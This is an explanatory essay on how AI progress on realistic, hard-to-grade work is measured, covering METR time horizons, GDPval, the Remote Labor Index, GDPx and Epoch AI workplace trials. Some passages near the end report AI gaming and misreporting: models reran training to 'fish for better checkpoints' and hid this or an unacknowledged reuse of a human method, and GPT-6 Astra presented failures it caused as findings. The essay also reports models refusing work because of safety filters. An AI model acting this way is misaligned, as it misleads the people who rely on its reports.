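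METR had hardly any other domains with short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether AI usually catches up in its weak areas or stays behind. The answer matters a lot for automation, because AI can't do a whole job until it has acquired the last skill the job requires.

### Running out of tasks

In January 2026 METR expanded its collection to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people at least eight hours. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even this set as nearly saturated.

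The next results showed that the measure becomes less precise as models saturate the tasks. METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, so one extra success among them raises the success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points. The ends of the interval differ by a factor of 6.5, or about 11 months of progress if horizons double every four months. In June, METR couldn't produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a case Metavert discusses under the heading of cheating.

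When a model succeeds at nearly all the tasks in a test set, its measured time horizon is only a lower bound. Measuring it more accurately requires longer tasks, which are slow and expensive to produce. To time five people on a 16-hour task, METR has to pay for 80 hours of skilled work, and some of those people will fail.

METR's November 2026 update also tested work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America, Kinniment and colleagues had models design new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored these tests and considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Meanwhile, some of the more easily checked abilities continued to improve exponentially.

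The scores for test design nevertheless rose over a year, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. A count of useful designs would have shown no progress over that year, as in the earlier example of a job with ten criteria, where quality improves for a long time before many results are usable. The zero doesn't mean that AI is standing still at this kind of work, but two verbal ratings are too little to estimate a growth rate. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

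### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Real assignments also provide messier work to study. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported how often agents completed research tasks at the company without help. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

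These four figures allow a rough reconstruction of the time horizon. If we represent each range by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, METR's curve gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. That is a doubling time of five months, not much longer than the four months METR has found on its own tasks in recent years. But the 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16.

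This may explain why Naam, whose argument about growth is based on the 80% horizon, sees a widening gap. Agents can now seemingly do many more of the long tasks, but they don't seem much more dependable on the short ones. That could happen if agents fail some short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as information they never received. The 80% figures are unreliable, though, because they lie far outside the range of the data.

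A large gap in level is less doubtful. Naam estimates that benchmark horizons are 33 to 41 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and Google. If horizons double every four months, a constant gap of that size would make a forecast date about 20 months later.

OpenAI's breakdown by kind of work doesn't fit the idea that AI is best at whatever is easiest to check. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that required code for running finished models. From August to October, the success rate was 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. A program can test infrastructure code much more easily than it can judge a message to colleagues, so verifier's law would suggest the opposite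 order.

One possible reason is that the communication tasks were shorter. Another is that whoever judged them was more lenient, since a mediocre message does less obvious damage than a broken server. Employees may also have changed what they assign to agents as the agents improved, and if they assigned harder work, the figures understate progress. Still, these numbers are some evidence against the view that agents do uniformly worse on hard-to-grade work.

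### Why benchmark scores rise together

Direct comparisons cover only a few kinds of work. For the rest, forecasters often rely on the fact that a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others.

The Epoch Capabilities Index turns this pattern into a single number. It gives each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and searches for the values that best reproduce the published scores. In simplified form, the expected score is

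score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D))),

where *s* describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model with *C* equal to *D* should score 50%. Because the difficulties are on a common scale, the index can compare models that never took the same tests, and it can keep rising after old benchmarks saturate.

Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) gives two possible explanations for why one number summarizes a model's benchmark scores so well. A general ability, somewhat like IQ in people, may underlie all the scores. Or AI companies may work on each domain separately, for instance by buying training data for it, and make sure that every new model improves in all of them.

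The two explanations have very different implications for work that nobody tests. Suppose companies train and test ten skills, each of which improves by ten points a year, and ignore an eleventh, such as settling a dispute in a team. The ten trend lines would look the same under either explanation. If a general ability produced the gains, and settling disputes draws on it, then AI has been getting better at settling disputes too. If the gains came from ten separate collections of training data, AI may be no better at it than before.

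Progress on measured skills is evidence of progress on unmeasured ones only if both depend on a general ability. Even then the evidence is weak, because an unmeasured skill such as settling disputes might depend on that ability only a little. A forecaster could be right that AI is getting better at settling disputes but badly wrong about how fast.

A high correlation alone doesn't favour either explanation. Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything companies work on, which would produce a strong correlation across several years of models even if the skills had nothing else in common. Comparing models of the same age from companies with different priorities would be more revealing. Epoch AI raises the possibility that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, concentrate their smaller budgets on a few central domains such as coding. If their models still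 kept up in the neglected domains, that would be good evidence for a general ability.

Agreement between METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index also tells us little about management, because the benchmarks in both are mostly easy to grade. Before METR's tasks became saturated, the logarithm of the time horizon was highly correlated with the index. The essay *METR Time Horizons* notes that both trends became about twice as fast in early 2024, and treats the index as a check on whether the speed-up was confined to coding. The index is useful for that, and Fithian's finding that METR's scale is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes can't explain the index's speed-up, because the index doesn't use task lengths.

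The same problem affects METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. That estimate used Epoch AI's index, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI). The case for a sustained acceleration also depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released, since the public ones could be read as showing a single jump. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that the measure consists of scores on well-specified tests, and that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Progress on unmeasured skills probably sped up too if a general ability drives the index, but the doubling may apply only to what companies test if they improve each domain separately.

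### Does training on checkable work carry over?

The two explanations can be tested against each other on skills that no company trains its models for. Epoch AI has some evidence on such skills. It keeps a set of puzzles, comparable to chess puzzles, based on a game it has not disclosed. AI systems have improved at them even though developers probably never trained on that game. On MirrorCode, where the task is to rebuild existing programs, systems do nearly as well in obscure programming languages as in popular ones, although they were trained on far less code in the obscure ones.

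These results count against the strictest version of the separate-domains explanation. If models improved only at what they had practised, they would not have improved at the hidden game. But a program can mark both the puzzles and MirrorCode, so the results show only that training on checkable work carries over to unfamiliar checkable work. Epoch AI considers it much less clear how far this extends to tasks that are harder to verify, though it leaves open the possibility that AI is now "getting better at everything all at once".

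Models still fall short on at least one skill that matters in most jobs, learning from experience. Epoch AI had models play a long strategy board game repeatedly to see whether they would improve. They played reasonably well from the start but got little or no better with practice. The game has a clear result, so difficulty of grading doesn't explain this gap.

The best 2026 evidence on hard-to-grade work is still the pair of results from METR and OpenAI. METR's ratings of test designs improved within a year, and OpenAI's agents did better at communication than at several kinds of coding. Both results suggest that at least some ability carries over from easily graded work. But companies can now use AI judges and rubrics to train models directly on hard-to-grade work, so an improvement could come from that rather than from training on maths and code. To separate the two causes, outside researchers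 would need to know what a company trained its models on, which companies rarely publish.

In its 2025 pilot, METR observed that agents made decent but incomplete progress on documentation, formatting and code quality. It thought agents might be improving at these softer goals as fast as at the core of the task, while remaining worse at them. The March study included too few models to tell whether this was true.

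## Tests built from paid work

METR's maintainers reviewed bug fixes, which are among the easiest kinds of work to benchmark. Since September 2025, several organisations have built benchmarks from paid professional work in many other fields, and some hire people to judge the results. One of these tests has run for just over a year, long enough to show a trend.

### GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues asked professionals, who had 14 years' experience on average, to turn their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the product the professional made in response, such as a document or spreadsheet. For 220 of the tasks, another expert from the same occupation compares unlabeled AI and human versions and picks the better one or calls a tie. The blinding isn't perfect, because OpenAI's models tended to use em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own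 name.

When the test launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. The much older GPT-4o had a win rate of 12.5%. Scores for OpenAI's models had risen roughly linearly, and newer models matched the experts within months.

The 47.6% counts ties as successes, which puts the score for parity above 50%. If experts call a fifth of pairs a tie, a model as good as the professionals will win 40% of comparisons, lose 40%, and score 60%. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard reports results both with and without ties.

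The experts also disagree often. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. We'd expect 71% agreement if each expert independently got the verdict wrong about 18% of the time. At that error rate, a model whose work was better in 30% of comparisons would score 37%, because random errors pull scores towards 50%. A model whose work was never better would still score about 18%, but GPT-4o scored 12.5%. This suggests that experts make fewer errors when the AI's work is plainly worse, so the problem mostly affects models that are fairly close to the professionals.

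A deliverable that loses the comparison may still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review GPT-5's losing entries. They rated about 29% of them bad or worse, including 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis. In 23% of cases, they thought GPT-5's version was better than the human's. Most of the rest were acceptable but weaker than the human's. In this respect, the score understates usable output, whereas SCORE overstates it.

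But using AI's work also takes time. The professionals needed an average of 404 minutes per task, and GPT-5 was 90 times as fast. An expert then needed 109 minutes to review the result. If the expert redoes the task from scratch whenever GPT-5's version isn't good enough, which at a 39% win rate is 61% of the time, the average comes to

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

That is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. Even if GPT-5 won every comparison, the time spent reviewing its work would limit the speed-up to about 3.6 times. Patwardhan and colleagues think this set-up is somewhat unfair to AI, because people get quicker at reviewing with practice and can adjust their instructions after a failure. The calculation still shows how a large rise in a benchmark score can lead to only a small rise in output while people have to check everything.

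### From 2.5% to 41.3% on freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety built with the data company Scale AI, appeared a month after GDPval. The best AI system tested succeeded on only 2.5% of its 240 projects, which had taken people a median of 11.5 hours. Mazeika and colleagues drew the projects from samples of past work that they bought from freelancers at an average of $41 each. One client wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a different cut of stone, plus realistic images of it in rose and yellow gold. Another wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and supplied only the voiceover.

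People judge every result by comparing the AI's files with the freelancer's and deciding whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues tried rubrics first but found that a piece could meet every criterion and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

Scale Labs' official leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, reports that its evaluators agree 94.4% of the time and that a majority vote among three people decides each result. That agreement rate is far higher than GDPval's 71%, mostly because AI so rarely succeeded. Two evaluators who each approved a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time. If they each approved a random 41%, they would agree only about 52% of the time, so an agreement rate for the newest models would be much more informative.

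The table shows how the automation rate rose, using figures from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and, for the last row, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of successes per failure.

| AI system | Automation rate | Log-odds | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | −3.66 | Launch set-up, up to $30 per project |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | −3.13 | Claude Cowork |
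| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | −2.40 | New set-up, up to $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | −1.67 | New set-up, up to $150 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | −0.35 | High effort, published by Anthropic |

Log-odds are useful here because percentage points make early progress look smaller than it is. A gain of 2.5 points doubles the success rate of a system that starts at 2.5%, but barely changes that of one that starts at 50%. Over the whole period, the best system went from one success for every 39 failures to about seven successes for every ten failures. That is a 27-fold improvement in the odds, or a rise of 3.3 in log-odds.

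The log-odds also rose at a fairly steady pace of about 0.25 a month. They rose by 2.0 in the first eight months or so, up to the results for Fable 5, and by another 1.3 in the roughly five months before 9 November, when Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Ten more months at that rate would take the score to around 90%.

The early figures are based on very few successes. A rate of 2.5% is about six projects out of 240, which is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 5%. But a rise to nearly 100 successes is too large to be due to chance.

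The change of set-up could explain part of it. At launch, each system worked either from a command line or by operating a screen. The Center for AI Safety later ran the models in their developers' own commercial coding tools, on a virtual desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and allowed up to 24 hours per project. A second AI agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the reviewer accepted it or the money ran out. This review seems likely to help a good deal. On GDPval, telling GPT-5 to check its formatting thoroughly and making a few other simple changes raised its win rate by 5 points.

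No model on Scale's leaderboard appears under both the old set-up and the new one, so the size of the change's effect is unknown. If the new set-up tripled the odds of success, that would account for 1.1 of the 3.3 rise in log-odds, and the rest would be about a ninefold improvement in the odds. The change doesn't affect a comparison in Anthropic's own table, where Fable 5.1 scored 17.9%, Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%. Fable 5.2 scored roughly twice as high as the best of these.

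Training on the test is a smaller worry, because Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the 240 projects private, but GDPval's 220 graded tasks are public. Mercor's leaderboard page, *APEX Benchmarks*, gives some idea of how much making questions public can affect scores. Mercor added its own questions to BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information online. Five models that had scored between 83% and 89% on the original scored between 47% and 73% on the extended version. The new questions may be harder, but the extended version also showed large differences between models that had scored almost equally on the original.

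Cost is a more serious limitation if the automation rate is used to forecast automation. The $150 budget for Fable 5 is three-quarters of the median project price. The Center for AI Safety set its caps so that few projects would reach them, and Anthropic has since lowered its prices, but a client who pays close to the cap and then has to check the work saves little.

### When a model replaces the human judges

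Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate it. Its AI judge opened both sets of files in real applications, inspected them as a client would, and decided whether the AI's work was acceptable. The researchers set the judge's threshold so that its approval rate for four earlier models roughly matched the human evaluators' rate of 3.3%.

They then used the judge on two newer models. It approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while the human evaluators approved 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

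A forecaster who relied on this judge would have been wrong about both how often the models succeeded and how fast they were improving. The odds of success rose about 2.7-fold between the earlier models and Opus 4.8 according to the human evaluators, but almost sevenfold according to the judge. In earlier examples, the gap between passing a test and doing usable work was treated as a constant discount, but here it grew as the models improved. Poor calibration may explain some of that growth, since the researchers fitted the threshold to models that hardly ever succeeded and had no reason to expect it to work as well for better ones.

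The Center for AI Safety thinks the main cause is that judging the work requires the same skills as doing it. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted a crude, untextured 3D model along with an attractive picture made with an image generator. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry, and AI agents are still weak at operating 3D software. As the models get better at producing work that looks right, a judge that relies on appearances will make more mistakes in their favour.

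### Scattered files and missing context

Both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give AI everything it needs at the start. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this helps by cutting the instructions for GDPval tasks to an average of 42% of their original length. The shorter versions left out details such as where to find the relevant data in the files. GPT-5 did worse on them, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

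Newer tests make the search for context part of the task. For *APEX–Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote tasks for Mercor. An agent has to do them in a simulated workplace, using several applications and the files it finds there. Sonnet 5.5 leads Mercor's leaderboard at 75.5%, give or take 4.7 points. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version, the *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, which Qwen4 Max leads at 59.1%. The two tests have different set-ups, so a forecaster shouldn't combine their scores into one trend.

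In June 2026, Artificial Analysis released a harder test of this kind, AA-Briefcase. Its 91 tasks come from projects that would last several weeks, and the information is spread across thousands of files, including Slack threads, emails, meeting transcripts and large data exports. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Fable 5 met a larger share of the rubric's criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of tasks. On 31 tasks, no model met half of the criteria.

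Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable work. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that were apparent only from several sources together, such as a figure in a spreadsheet that a later email had corrected. A busy reviewer could easily miss these errors too, because finding them requires much of the same reading.

GDPx, released by the research firm SemiAnalysis on 2 November 2026, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law and software engineering. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reported that the best model scored 12%. In the finance example that Under30CEO describes, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent gets eight hours and has to find the facts it needs in some 2,000 files.

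Opus 5.5 came first in that initial ranking, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance (Tamindir, *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*). Later that month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked the newer GPT-6.2 Astra first.

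The scoring affects what 12% means. Menow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* explains that all 11 fields count equally, and that some are marked pass or fail while others allow partial scores. Since Opus 5.5 got nothing in finance or law, it must have averaged nearly 15% in the other nine. The zeros suggest that finance and law are pass-or-fail fields, in which case the scores could hide a lot of partial progress. Safety filters also made some models refuse work. Without the three fields where the filters intervened (cybersecurity, biology and alignment), GPT-6 Astra would have come first. The refusals matter to a company that wants to use the model, but they aren't evidence of how difficult realistic work is.

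These tests all have a good claim to realism, yet the same models get wildly different scores on them.

| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 73.5% | 68.6% |
| AA-Briefcase, version 1.1 (share of criteria met) | 61.2% | 61.5% |
| Remote Labor Index | 21.3% | 17.9% |
| GDPx | 12.0% | 8.5% |

In the first row, Opus 5.5 passes nearly three-quarters of the tasks in APEX-Agents, which cover banking, consulting and corporate law. In the last row, the same model scores zero in both finance and law on GDPx. Neither result measures the share of legal or financial work AI can do, because the builders chose how hard to make the tasks. Nearly every current model scores zero in law and finance on GDPx, which makes it useful for measuring future progress in those fields, but the zeros reflect the difficulty of the tasks as much as the ability of the models.

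Partial credit can also hide differences in quality. On AA-Briefcase, Gemini 4 Carbon and Opus 5.5 meet nearly the same share of the criteria, 61.8% and 61.2%. Anthropic's table also gives Elo ratings, which summarise direct comparisons between models' work. Opus 5.5 is ahead by 189 points, so on the usual Elo scale its work would win about three out of four comparisons with Gemini's. Mazeika and colleagues had the same problem with rubrics for freelance projects.

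### Is realistic work catching up?

In the autumn of 2025, the best AI systems nearly matched professionals on GDPval's self-contained tasks but failed 39 out of 40 freelance projects. Mazeika and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to scope. Many GDPval tasks, such as writing and web search, are common to many professions, while the freelance projects require complete products, often in specialised formats. It was reasonable then to suspect that AI would improve much more slowly on whole projects than on easily graded tasks.

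The rise to 41.3% counts against that, at least as a general rule. METR's curve for its original software tasks implies that the log-odds of success rise by about 0.6 each time the time horizon doubles, or 1.8 a year at one doubling every four months. On the Remote Labor Index, they rose by 3.3 in just over a year. The comparison is rough, because log-odds rise faster on a test whose tasks are all about equally hard for AI than on one with a wide range of difficulty. But the results show no sign that growth on projects like these is permanently slower, and we would expect to see some sign if it were.

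The rise on the Remote Labor Index may reflect better visual skills rather than a better ability to deal with messiness. Much of the index is visual work, such as 3D modelling, architecture and video. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 also did much better than Fable 5.1 on other visual and spatial tests, scoring 73.4% instead of 44.8% on reading charts and 64.9% instead of 27.6% on a robotics simulation. It describes Fable 5.2 as its best model for designing objects. On AA-Briefcase, where the difficulty is in piecing together scattered information, Fable 5.1 met 61.5% of the criteria and Fable 5.2 met 66.1%. That is a rise of 0.2 in log-odds, compared with 1.2 on the Remote Labor Index.

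Part of that difference could come from the scoring, since a small improvement on each criterion can make many nearly acceptable projects acceptable. But AI's low scores in 2025 could also have been mostly due to poor visual perception and clumsy use of design software, just as similar weaknesses may have caused its short time horizons for computer use. If so, the Remote Labor Index shows that AI can catch up quickly in a weak skill once developers work on it, but it provides much less evidence about work that depends on unstated goals and missing information.

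There is still little evidence on how fast AI is improving at that kind of work. AA-Briefcase is six months old and has already changed version, and GDPx is only a month old. It is easier to establish that current performance is low. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch AI tested six models on its own tasks, none met the standard it sets for employees.

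The Remote Labor Index also makes the gap harder to express as a delay. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take people less than two hours and steadily worse on longer ones, the pattern that time horizons require. On the Remote Labor Index, success didn't fall with task length, and for some models it rose slightly. AI could finish some digital art or coding tasks in minutes that would take a person hours, but it couldn't transcribe a piece of music or playtest a game in real time, both of which are quick for a skilled person. The Center for AI Safety therefore decided against reporting time horizons, and the data don't support converting the 41.3% into a task length.

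### Work that fits in a folder

Human judges let benchmark builders include work that no program can mark, but the work must still produce something a judge can inspect. Mazeika and colleagues kept 43 of Upwork's 64 categories, excluding those that involved, for example, client interaction, physical labour or results that take too long to judge. They collected 550 projects and kept fewer than half, covering 23 categories.

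One of the categories the project dropped was back-end development, the programming behind a website that visitors never see, because evaluators couldn't easily assess it on the project's web-based platform. So the project left out a kind of software work that automatic tests handle well, and kept logos and animations, which automatic tests can't handle at all. Human grading still favors work that is easy to benchmark, but that now means work a person can judge by opening some files for a limited time, rather than work a program can check. An advertisement's faults are visible immediately, while a structural drawing's may appear only when someone builds from it.

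The tests with scattered files relax only one restriction. In AA-Briefcase, an agent can read months of other people's Slack messages, which is an improvement on a tidy brief, but the messages are a fixed record. An employee who found two contradictory figures would probably ask the colleague who sent them, and much of the skill is knowing whom to ask and how to ask without annoying them. Ho's unanswered emails had a similar problem, since the inbox didn't show whether Ho wanted the job.

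Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argue that choosing fields by their share of GDP or by O*NET's list of occupations is a mistake. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where the most capable models quickly pay for themselves, so they leave out government, real estate and insurance. This may be a sensible way to forecast AI companies' revenue, but using it to forecast automation across the economy means judging work by what companies can earn from selling AI to do it, rather than by the value of the work. The two can differ a lot where wages are low or customers are slow to buy.

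The 14 companies that supplied the GDPx tasks also sell training data to AI developers, according to Tamindir. The test therefore covers fields where somebody already knows how to turn the work into reliably graded tasks, and where developers can buy more of them. If verifier's law is right, GDPx scores should rise quickly, but the rise would be weak evidence of how well AI can do work that nobody can turn into such tasks.

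Even a very good score on the Remote Labor Index doesn't measure how much work AI can do in the categories the index leaves out. Suppose its 23 categories account for half of what clients spend on freelancers, and that AI's successes are spread evenly across cheap and expensive projects. A success rate of 41.3% then means that AI can do about 21% of all freelance work by value, plus an unknown share of the other half, so the total could be anywhere from 21% to 71%. A higher score on the existing projects would raise both ends of that range but not narrow it.

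## Workplace trials: organisations testing AI on their own tasks

The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that an outsider can't judge by opening some files for a limited time. Employers can judge much more of their own work, because they already decide every day whether work is good enough to use. In a workplace trial, an organisation gives an AI tasks that its staff do, with the context they would have, and judges the results by the same standard it sets for them. These trials are small, because each task takes a lot of human time to set up and grade, and their results depend on one organisation's taste.

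Ho argued for such trials in the February 2026 essay for Epoch AI. Ho estimated that the experts' working time for GDPval alone cost about $700,000, yet AI soon matched the experts without much visible effect on the economy. Ho concluded that forecasters should accept less rigour, test AI on whatever people regularly do at work, and repeat the test as models improve.

### Three tasks from one researcher's job

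Ho chose three tasks that people had done at Epoch AI, mostly Ho's own, and favoured ones that seemed hard for AI. Ho spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get an AI system to do each one, and counted an attempt as a success only if the result was good enough to use.

The first task was to rebuild a web page for an economic model of automation. The model has more than forty parameters, which visitors can change to see graphs of the effects. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had access to the original page and the paper behind it. It quickly built a working site that looked good, but some features were missing and many of the numbers were badly wrong. Growth in world output started at 5 to 6% a year, fell to 3% as automation increased, and then rose again. Most economists would find that odd, but the site would pass a test that only checked whether the graphs appeared. A better automatic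 test could enter the same parameters on both sites and compare the results, much as MirrorCode does with rebuilt programs.

For the second task, Claude Opus 4.5 had to write an article on how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025, a topic Ho had already written about. It received the survey data and some earlier articles as style examples. The first draft had no graphs, skipped some survey questions, and explained one result with unsupported claims. Ho sent about forty comments over two rounds. Claude added graphs and links, but the article still had misplaced labels, factual errors and stilted prose, and Ho preferred to start from scratch. Ho thought weak data analysis, poor graphs and unfamiliarity with Ho's preferences had hurt Claude's work more than its prose had. If so, progress on coding benchmarks should help with part of this task, even though the task is hard to grade.

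The last task, which went worst, was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Substack, a newsletter platform, and to Epoch AI's website. This tedious work takes Ho about two hours. Claude, working in a browser, wrongly reported that a menu hadn't opened, and later tried to read the article one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, copied the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the post to more than ten thousand subscribers.

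Verifier's law would not suggest this order, because a program could check the published text against the original in a second, while judging an article takes an editor. But publishing requires an agent to operate a screen, which agents were still weak at, and practising on a live newsletter is awkward because one wrong click could send a mistake to every reader. This weakness may be temporary. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report progress on Slay the Spire, a strategy game that models play by clicking on the screen. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to beat it to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty.

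Three failures are weak evidence about how much of Ho's work AI could do. If AI could do half of such tasks, it would fail three in a row one time in eight, and Ho had deliberately picked hard ones. Success on all three, which Ho thought more likely than not by about early 2029, wouldn't necessarily eliminate the job. For example, Epoch AI's staff prepare for podcast interviews by thinking of questions in advance. If AI did that better than they do, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the conversation, which is much harder to test.

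### Two-thirds of the rubric

Epoch AI then expanded Ho's experiment into the Epoch Automation Reports. As Mantell and Stewart describe it, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace, its own Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

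In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. The rubrics describe what Epoch AI expects from its staff, so a score of 100% would mean that it could hand the task over to AI. At 65%, someone still has to find and fix the mistakes. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back all of these results if an employee had submitted them. They also warn that AI may be less than 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier items first.

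In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on how much text the models could produce so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. If the models would have answered 80% of the questions correctly with a higher limit, and the low limit cut off runs at random, they would have scored only about 62% and looked much weaker than they are. A rubric can give credit for a sensible research question and a clear write-up, but that credit means little if the main conclusion is false.

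The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. For example, Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch AI removed that task from the test and now partly automates it. But when Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic from many examples of Epoch AI's style, it included too much information for the graphic to communicate well. An Epoch AI designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. Both tasks involve drawing a chart, but the second also requires deciding what to leave out, and a program can't easily check that decision.

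This is good evidence of a gap in level at one employer, but it can't show whether the gap is growing. In Hong's 17 November follow-up, the six models that fell short of the standard for employees included the two that led the Epoch Capabilities Index. All six would have fallen short whether the best model met 66% of the criteria or 95%, so the result alone is a poor guide to the speed of progress, like the count of usable jobs in the earlier example with ten criteria.

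Removing the chart task also makes AI look less capable, as replacing mastered items does on other benchmarks. Adding it back would presumably mean AI could do one task in 12. Anyone who uses the reports to forecast automation should therefore consider which tasks have been removed from the test, as well as the scores on the remaining ones.

Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks. Mantell and Stewart note that the best open-weight models are six to seven months behind the leading closed models on cybersecurity tests. If the lag is similar for office work, the leading models may have mastered Epoch AI's well-defined tasks only in the past year, so there has been little time to see whether their judgement will also improve.

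### Can AI do AI research?

AI research pays well, and much of it is hard to grade. A benchmark can easily measure whether an agent has made a program run faster, but less easily whether the agent can think of a worthwhile idea, try it out and recognise whether it worked.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two AI models to invent a training method that beat a strong existing technique. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method invented by humans, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the human method. Each had no internet access and 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, or about four months on one processor. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

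On a generous assessment, Sol scores 35%, but its method made training much slower, and the improvement seems to have come from older techniques that it had access to. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the mean. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up didn't mention them.

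The task had a numerical score, so difficulty of grading can't fully explain why the models did badly. But Owen and Bye had to check how each model got its score before they could trust it. A benchmark that relied on the models' own reports would have given both models better scores.

A lack of ideas was only part of the problem. The newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper during training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, but its write-up didn't mention this. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but gave up after several experiments went badly. In a separate experiment, Fable 5 received the text of the paper. None of the three models matched the original result.

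The comparison is demanding because researchers publish the methods that work and abandon many that don't. We can't tell how far behind the models are without knowing how often skilled researchers would succeed with the same brief and budget. The test also covers only one invention, though Owen and Bye plan to extend it. They believe that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two strong papers that were not yet public, without showing them the papers. The papers' authors, who knew each question best, then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. As in Epoch AI's tests, the models did better at the well-defined part of the work.

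Kirgis and colleagues call this method shadow evaluation. They prefer it to sending AI-written papers to real conferences, where overstretched reviewers often disagree and one acceptance doesn't show how many AI papers were rejected first. But the two rejections don't count strongly against the AI, because leading machine-learning conferences reject roughly three-quarters of submissions, so two typical human papers would both be rejected more than half the time. The graders had also spent months on their own answers, which made them good at spotting errors but perhaps less open to a different approach.

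The AI as Normal Technology team calls its findings in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* tentative and says it is working on a larger sample and newer models. It expects training on verifiable tasks to speed up narrow work, such as making AI more efficient, but not to produce explosive progress in AI as a whole. The two rejections are consistent with that view, but also with agents learning to do the rest in a year or two.

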